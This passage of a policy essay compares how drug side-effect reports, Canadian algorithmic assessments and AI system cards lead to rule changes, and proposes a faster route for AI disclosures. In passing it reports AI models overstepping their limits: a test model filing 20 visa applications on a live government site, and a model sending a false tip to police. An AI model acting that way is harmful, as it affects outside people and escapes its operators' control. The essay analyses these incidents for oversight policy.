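American drug companies must report a serious and unexpected side effect to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 15 days of learning about it. Doctors and patients may report too. The FDA receives more than two million reports a year, and its staff search them for patterns that might mean a drug is causing harm.

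Until 2007, the FDA could not order a new warning on a drug and had to negotiate with the manufacturer. This contributed to a long delay in warning about the heart risks of the painkiller Vioxx. That year Congress gave the agency the power to require label changes, with a deadline at each stage. After the FDA notifies a company of new safety information, the company has 30 days to propose new wording or explain why none is needed. If they still disagree after a short discussion, the FDA can order the change.

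The FDA used its new powers early on to strengthen the warning on fluoroquinolones, a family of antibiotics that includes ciprofloxacin. In 2006 the consumer group Public Citizen found 262 reports of ruptured tendons in the FDA's database and petitioned for a stronger warning. It sued in January 2008 because the agency had not answered. That July the FDA told the manufacturers to add a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, citing side-effect reports and published research.

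This label change bound every maker of a whole class of drugs, so it is much closer to a rule than a recall is. It is still not quite a rule in the sense used for the AI cases, because a label belongs to a product. The reports were clearly a reason for the change, but they had been in the database for years, and the FDA acted only after an outside group had counted them and gone to court.

We know more about how often reports lead to changes in drug regulation than in any other field, because Congress also required the FDA to publish a list of the possible risks it is examining. Dhodapkar, Shi and colleagues (*BMJ*, 2022) followed 603 entries from 2008 to 2019. By the end of 2021, the FDA had resolved nearly 70% of them, and some of the rest had been open for many years. Almost four in five of the resolved entries led to some action, usually a new label. That rate is high, but the list contains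 only patterns that FDA staff had already judged worth examining. In a sample from 2014 and 2015, published research supported only about a third of the FDA's actions, so the agency may sometimes warn about effects that the drug does not cause.

The raw reports are poor data because they don't show how many patients took the drug without trouble, and a patient who falls ill after taking a pill may have fallen ill anyway. Most side effects also go unreported. Hazell and Shakir's 2006 review of 37 studies found a median under-reporting rate of 94%.

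### Canada's algorithmic impact assessments

Canada's assessments resemble AI disclosures more closely than crash or side-effect reports do, because officials write them before anything has gone wrong. Since 2020, federal departments have had to complete one before they use software to make or support decisions about people, such as whether to grant a visa. The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk and 41 about precautions. The answers rate the system from one to four, and higher ratings bring stricter duties, such as expert review and a human making the final decision. Departments must publish the results.

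The Treasury Board Secretariat, which manages government administration, wrote both the questionnaire and the directive that requires it. After its third review of the directive, in April 2023, the Secretariat extended the rules to systems that affect the government's own employees, told departments to publish at least a summary of their expert reviews, and lengthened the interval between its own reviews of the directive from six months to two years.

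One office sets the questions, can read every answer and revises the rules, so on paper this is the shortest route. But the directive does not require the reviewers to study the assessments. Before the 2023 changes, the Secretariat consulted departments, academics and civil society groups, which could explain all three changes. The assessments may also have helped, since someone reading the published ones might well have noticed that the expert reviews behind them stayed private. Without a document that ties an amendment to what an assessment contained, the case gets the grade "no trace".

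The collection is also small. In 2024, researchers led by Joanna Redden of Western University listed more than 300 automated tools in use across the federal government. At the time, departments had published fewer than 20 assessments. The directive does not cover all of those tools, but the size of the gap suggests many departments either fell outside it or ignored it. A reviewer relying on the published assessments would have learned about a small and probably unrepresentative share of the government's tools.

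### What the working routes have in common

| Route | Who reports | Who analyses | Who must respond | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's reporting system | Pilots and other aviation workers | NASA's specialists | Nobody | Alerts to regulators and industry |
| NTSB recommendations | The NTSB, after its own investigations | The NTSB | The Secretary of Transportation, in 90 days | Spacing behind Boeing 757s, 1994 |
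| Federal crash order | Vehicle companies | NHTSA | The company, if NHTSA requires a recall | The reporting order, 2025 |
| California vehicle reports | Vehicle companies | The DMV | The company, to the DMV's questions | Reporting rules and milder penalties, 2026 |
| Side-effect reports | Drug companies, doctors and patients | The FDA | The company, in 30 days | Warning on fluoroquinolones, 2008 |
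| Canadian assessments | Federal departments | The Treasury Board Secretariat, if it chooses | Nobody | The directive, 2023, with no traced link |

The routes that changed safety, rather than just producing paperwork, all include someone whose job is to look across many cases. Someone who counts 262 ruptured tendons can learn much more than a doctor who reports one.

They also have a deadline or a power that makes the analysis hard to ignore. The NTSB needs a right to an answer because it cannot change a rule itself, whereas the FDA can order the new label. NASA has neither that right nor that power, and although its alerts may well have prevented accidents, it is much harder to show that they changed a rule.

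Even the good routes depended on outsiders. Public Citizen analysed reports that the FDA already had, which it could do only because the FDA's database was public. San Franciscans reported stoppages that companies had no duty to disclose. Officials had the information and the authority to act, but someone outside the agency had to press them to do so.

### Where AI is different

Because only a few companies train frontier models, an AI regulator could read every system card in full and call the people who wrote it, whereas NHTSA had to serve its order on 108 companies. But the small number of companies also makes confidential reporting harder. NASA can conceal which pilot filed a report because thousands fly each day. An engineer who reports a near miss at an AI developer may be one of a dozen people who knew about it, and so could be identified even with the company's name removed.

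AI also changes much faster than a drug. Ciprofloxacin had been on sale in the United States for more than twenty years when it got its boxed warning, and the warning was still useful because the molecule was the same. A developer may replace a model within months. Most models would be replaced in the two years that passed between Public Citizen's petition and the FDA's decision, so a rule prompted by one model's faults would have to cover a type of behaviour that later models might share. Automated vehicles already present this problem. The Congressional Research Service points out that frequent software updates make a vehicle's past mileage a less reliable guide to its safety.

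The hardest difference to overcome is that crash and side-effect reports describe past events, while a system card's warning about biological weapons is a forecast based on a test. Officials can count crashes and side effects even if they disagree about the cause, but the forecast gives them nothing to count yet.

In medicine, the trials that companies run before a drug goes on sale are a closer parallel. The FDA tells companies what a trial has to show and sees the results before deciding whether to allow the drug. AI developers, by contrast, mostly choose their own tests and thresholds.

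Reports of AI incidents are more like other fields' reports than system cards are. The Hugging Face attack gave investigators a specific event to reconstruct, as a crash does for the NTSB. California's AI law did not cover the attack, though the state's vehicle regulator now wants a report whenever a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane.

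## How could AI disclosures be routed so that rules are revised?

The US Secretary of Transportation has 90 days to answer a safety recommendation, but no official who receives AI companies' filings has a deadline for deciding whether to revise a rule in response. Adding a deadline to the existing laws would help, but the official would also need information that can be compared across companies and the power to make changes based on it.

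A complete route would have eight parts: standard fields, a named recipient, a duty to read and sort disclosures, comparison across companies, thresholds that trigger a review, a duty to reply in public, a scheduled revision, and a power to amend rules without a new statute. Existing proposals include several of these. The history of one warning from early 2025 suggests how slowly information moves without them.

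### Twenty-two months from a warning to a review

In the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, published on 24 February 2025, Anthropic said its next model might well need ASL-3 safeguards, the company's protections for models that could significantly help people make biological or nuclear weapons.

| Date | Event | Time since the warning |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February 2025 | Anthropic publishes the warning | None |
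| 22 May 2025 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards | 3 months |
| 17 June 2025 | The California working group cites the warning | Almost 4 months |
| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 | 7 months |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect | 10 months |
| 1 January 2027 | The state's yearly reports begin | 22 months |

Anthropic had already acted on its own forecast by the time the working group cited it. By September 2026, the company had moved two generations past Claude 3.7 Sonnet by version number, from 3 to 5, with at least six newer releases: Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 (with the related Fable 5) and Mythos 5.1.

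The first reports are due from 1 January 2027, according to the law firm ZwillGen, but they can only inform or advise the Legislature, so they won't necessarily change any rule that month either. If legislators acted on the advice immediately and followed SB 53's timetable, the new text would apply from January 2028, 34 months after the warning.

This count is a little unfair to California, which had no law on frontier models in February 2025 and spent seven of the 22 months passing one. But even if a warning had been published on the day SB 53 took effect, the first reports would have come 12 months later and an amended law 24 months later.

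### What companies should have to report

The route starts with a duty to publish or file. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reports that in September 2026 four senators from both parties, Chris Coons, Katie Britt, Brian Schatz and James Lankford, proposed that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies. The senators had first asked eight companies for timely, consistent disclosures in December 2025, in letters that called model and system cards "the closest equivalent to nutrition labels for AI models" (Office of Sen. Katie Britt, *U.S. Senators Katie Britt, Brian Schatz, Colleagues Press AI Companies*, 2025).

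A nutrition label is useful because every packet lists the same things. System cards do not, and several proposals would standardise them.

Brooks and colleagues want NIST to design a policy model card with at least six fields: the model's purpose, its data, its performance, its known limits and risks, its likely effects on society, and comparable models from other countries. Companies would adopt the card voluntarily, though a federal agency could require one before buying a product. The fields would help a legislator understand a model already on sale. Anthropic's February warning would not have obviously fit any of them, because it was about a model that did not exist yet.

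McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting test results in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. It covers tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons, and comes with a three-page template. A developer would explain what each test measures, how it ran the test and how the result affected its decisions, so that an official could judge how much weight a score deserves. California's committee staff needed the same kind of detail about the blackmail test, which STREAM's first version would not have covered.

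In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published a framework that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). A standard measure of that use would have made it harder for Anthropic to write only that AI was "not yet" doubling the speed of its research when its central estimate of the speedup was just below twofold.

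The most useful addition would be a forecast that officials can compare across developers. In the same week of February 2025, Anthropic wrote of a "substantial probability" and OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp". Readers can't tell from these phrases which company was more worried. Officials could use a form to ask every developer for the percentage chance that a model it releases in the next 12 months will significantly help a novice make a biological weapon. They could later check the answers against what happened and learn whose forecasts to trust.

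Companies will object to the extra work of another form, and smaller developers have the better case. A few standard pages add little for a developer that already writes a card of more than 240 pages. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill on frontier models, based its tiers of duties on a developer's size when it was introduced in July 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. H.R. 8094, a separate transparency bill before the U.S. Congress, would reduce duplication by directing the FTC to let a company comply through a system card. It also provides for a machine-readable format and one central location, so that officials would not have to search company blogs.

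Trade secrets are a harder problem, and the usual answer is to write two versions. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, proposed that developers report safety-critical information to government, other companies and civil society, with the amount of detail varying by recipient. Similarly, under H.R. 8094, the FTC would decide separately what developers must give the agency and what they must make public, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026). A company would also have to identify and briefly justify each redaction, according to ConductAtlas, a commentary site.

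Having two versions of a disclosure protects a company from its competitors, but not from a leak or theft at the agency. A file that explains exactly how a model helped with a weapon would be dangerous if it got out. Officials could instead read such details at the company and take only their conclusions back to the agency.

### One recipient, with a duty to read

Events in October 2026 illustrate why the law should name a single recipient. That month Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after a practice form failed to load. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, announced that developers must disclose such incidents immediately. A few days later the task force put Emil Michael, a senior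 Pentagon official, in charge of designing a reporting process. The next day NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing.

Official guidance counts as a rule, and this guidance came only a few days after the company's disclosure, which makes it one of the fastest rule changes to follow one. But three agencies could hardly have drafted it in that time. They had presumably started after the summer's break-ins, so the visa applications could have affected little more than the timing.

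The content is better than California's. The three agencies count an incident whenever an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is affected. They also define near misses and offer channels for reporting them. But a developer now has three agencies to write to, and a fourth process is coming from Michael. It also has separate duties to California and, from January 2027, to New York. Each office could reasonably assume that another was dealing with the problem.

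The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to receive incident reports and registrations and oversee outside verifiers, with the power to make rules under the Act, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Reports would then reach an official who can act on them, which most system cards currently do not. The July text, U.S. Congress' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), counts "loss of control" of a model as an incident even if no one was hurt.

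Legislators need some of the information too. The AI Incident Reporting Act, which Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced in June 2026, would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days of discovering them. Commerce would have 48 hours to report the most serious incidents to congressional leaders and committee chairs, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Including capabilities is an improvement because developers would have to report some dangers before they caused an incident. Anthropic's February forecast might still have fallen outside the bill, since the company had not yet discovered the capability in a finished model.

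Cal OES could receive filings without learning anything from them. The recipient should therefore be required to read every filing within, say, seven days and sort it as urgent, worth comparing with others, or routine. Staff should also record who read each filing and how they classified it, so that auditors and legislators can check.

With so few frontier developers, a small team could do this work, but it has to include people who understand the tests.

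Companies will probably write more guardedly when the reader has power over them. Hoefer explains that a candid incident report may show what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which would all help someone suing the company. In July 2026, for example, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. The company detected this in late September and told the police in early October, and the police then criticised the delay. A company that expects such criticism may look less hard for future incidents.

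The law could reduce this fear by barring claimants from using the report itself as evidence, while leaving them free to prove the same facts in other ways. It could also punish late or missing reports more severely than embarrassing ones. The SAFE AI Act, a draft House bill, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This would give companies a strong reason to prevent harm, but also to have lawyers edit their reports. The draft would partly offset this by placing government evaluators inside companies, where they would not depend on the reports.

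### Comparison and triggers

The companies' answers need a common format and someone to compare them. The recipient's staff could compare them every three months and publish the result without its sensitive details. An odd answer would then stand out, as Facebook's count of complaints did beside YouTube's.

Comparing companies' disclosures also makes a warning harder to dismiss. If one company writes that its models may soon help with biological weapons, a sceptic can attribute the warning to caution or marketing. In February 2025, two competitors published such warnings within days of each other, but no rule-maker was required to notice.

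A review should begin automatically once the evidence reaches a stated level. The amount of computing power used in training, on which California and the EU largely rely, is a poor trigger for this purpose. Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that DeepSeek's latest models fell below California's threshold, although US government testing found them far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Better triggers would come from the filings themselves:

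- two developers forecast that they will reach the same dangerous capability within a year
- one developer reports that it has crossed its own threshold
- the same kind of safeguard fails in three incidents
- a developer leaves a required field blank

Companies can game any of these triggers. If a review starts when a developer puts a risk at 20%, a cautious manager may report 19% to avoid one. Snap avoided a duty to consult the UK regulator because a risk was rated "medium" rather than "high". Under Moran's bill, Commerce would set the reporting thresholds in consultation with AI developers, who know the technology best but would also be influencing how often they are examined.

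Officials should therefore be able to open a review without a trigger, and someone other than the developer should check the figures. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the Super Intelligence Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. These auditors would help most if they could report a misleading answer to the agency without the company's permission.

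A trigger based on tests before release will also miss dangers that emerge in use. In Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, Daniel Ho of Stanford urges legislators to add reports of harm after release, so that government can "learn about the technology as it evolves". The same office should receive the test results and the harm reports, because a failure in use may show that a test was too easy.

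### A public answer and a changed text

Once a review is open, the official should have 90 days to publish an answer. The official could announce a proposed change, issue guidance immediately, or keep the rule as it is and give reasons. Any of these answers would have to discuss the disclosure in an official document, which guarantees the fourth step. A refusal with reasons is also useful, because critics can dispute the reasons and a later official can check whether they still apply. If the evidence is secret, the official can describe the pattern without naming the company, though some readers will guess which company it is because there are so few developers.

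Reviews also need a fixed date, to catch problems that never reach a trigger. The U.S. Congress bill *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) would have required the Secretary of Commerce to recommend any changes to its definition of a frontier model at least every two years, based on models' ability to pose chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber risks. Tying the revision to capabilities was a good idea, but two years is too long when one company makes six releases in 19 months. A yearly review would be more realistic. It should cover all the reporting rules and remove requirements from which officials have learned nothing, as California's vehicle regulator eventually did with disengagement reports.

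Someone must then be able to change the rules. Congress is poorly suited to routine updates. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would avoid this delay by giving the Under Secretary a narrow power to make rules after public comment. The Office of Rep. Trahan describes 180-day deadlines for three sets of rules, including minimum requirements for companies' safety frameworks. Those deadlines seem to apply to the first version of the rules, but 180 days would also suit revisions.

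Many people will distrust an official who can rewrite the rules alone. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*, Neil Chilson, a former FTC chief technologist, suggests that companies may be wary of how the agency makes rules, especially while critics accuse it of politicisation. The Commerce Department's sudden order against two Anthropic models in June 2026 gives companies further reason for concern.

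The best protection is for the statute to list the few things the official may change, such as report fields, test methods, triggers and the definition of an incident. Only legislators could add bans or penalties. In the EU, either the Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act. Congress could not copy that system, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress can overturn an agency's decision only by passing a law. Congress has a faster procedure for passing such laws, and companies can challenge a rule in court.

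If the statute deals only with disclosure, even an excellent official can use disclosures only to improve disclosure, which is mostly what happened with platform reports. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, wrote to the Senate in September that transparency would not be enough without "binding federal standards", and that government should set those standards instead of companies. I think they are right that no route for disclosures can make up for the absence of a standard. But legislators also need a way for disclosures to lead to revisions, or the standard would soon be out of date.

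Frequent revision could also tie rules too closely to the latest system card. Developers would face new requirements each time a rival published an alarming test result, and a rule written around one model's fault might make no sense for its successor. Requiring forecasts from two developers, or repeated failures, prevents some of this. Revised rules should also refer to a capability or type of behaviour instead of a particular model, and should expire unless renewed at the yearly review.

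### What the federal bills would do with information

By early December 2026, Congress had three broad proposals on frontier AI. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a discussion draft soon after. Lori Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, and Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December (Targeted News Service carried his statement). Hashim and colleagues report that all three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department and create a system for evaluating advanced models.

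MONITOR, FRONTIER and SAFE differ in how officials would learn about a model. Under MONITOR, a developer would need approval before release, so an official would have to reach a decision on every model. This would make officials more certain to read disclosures than any duty to file them would. MONITOR and FRONTIER would leave the checking to independent verification organisations, whereas under SAFE, government evaluators would test models before companies used them internally or released them.

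They also differ in what officials could do with the information. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so its reports would probably lead mainly to better reporting. Under SAFE, models would have to meet government standards. CAISI could also respond to a troubling disclosure by requiring companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow or to keep a specified level of human oversight.

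| Part of the route | Step it secures | Nearest proposal | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fields | Publication | STREAM and H.R. 8094 | A comparable forecast |
| Named recipient | Delivery | FRONTIER's Under Secretary | Links to state offices |
| Duty to read and sort | Reading | MONITOR's approval before release | A view across models |
| Comparison | Reading | H.R. 8094's machine-readable format | Someone who must compare |
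| Triggers for review | From reading to citation | AI Incident Reporting Act | They trigger a report, not a review of the rules |
| Public reply | Citation | None traced | A deadline |
| Scheduled revision | Changed text | The 2024 bill | A shorter interval and a wider scope |
| Power to amend | Changed text | FRONTIER's rulemaking and SAFE's standards | A duty to use it when evidence changes |

The public reply row is the emptiest. In her office's 2026 release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, Rep. Sara Jacobs describes SAFE as "built to adapt as the technology changes" but does not explain what would oblige anyone to adapt it. The sponsors are still asking for comments, so they could easily add a duty to answer evidence within 90 days.

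### The same warning on a faster route

Suppose a law with all eight parts had been in force when Anthropic published its warning.

| Deadline | Date | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| On publication | 24 February 2025 | Anthropic files the card and the standard form |
| 7 days | 3 March 2025 | Staff read the forecast and mark it for comparison; OpenAI's warning has also arrived |
| 30 days | 26 March 2025 | Staff compare the two forecasts, which trigger a review |
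| 90 days after the review opens | 24 June 2025 | The official publishes an answer and a proposed change |
| 180 days after the answer | 21 December 2025 | The amended rule is final |

The whole process takes 300 days (about ten months), compared with 22 months until California's first scheduled reports and 34 months until a possible change in its law. The deadlines are realistic. The official gets as long to answer as the Secretary of Transportation does, and the time allowed for writing the rule is the same as it would be under the FRONTIER Act.

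The official might have proposed that any developer unable to rule out that its model could seriously help someone make biological weapons must have safeguards in place before release, and show an independent tester that they work. Anthropic added its own safeguards that May without being told to. The rule would have mattered for competitors with weaker safeguards or none. SB 53 requires them only to publish and follow their own policies.

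But even this route would have been too slow for the model the warning was about. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 about a month before the official's answer was due, and Opus 4.1 followed before the rule was final. Revising a general rule takes time because the public has to comment on it, and cutting the comment period would greatly strengthen the complaint about unaccountable power. Responding to an immediate danger requires a separate emergency power over individual models. The SAFE draft would give the Commerce Secretary that power almost at once.

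The review might not have led to a new rule. Anthropic was uncertain about its forecast, and an official might reasonably have asked for better tests first. In that case, the public would at least have had the official's reasons in June 2025 and a date for revisiting the question.

The route also has to exist before a warning arrives. Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three bills, but most of its measures would start only 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would take effect in July 2028.
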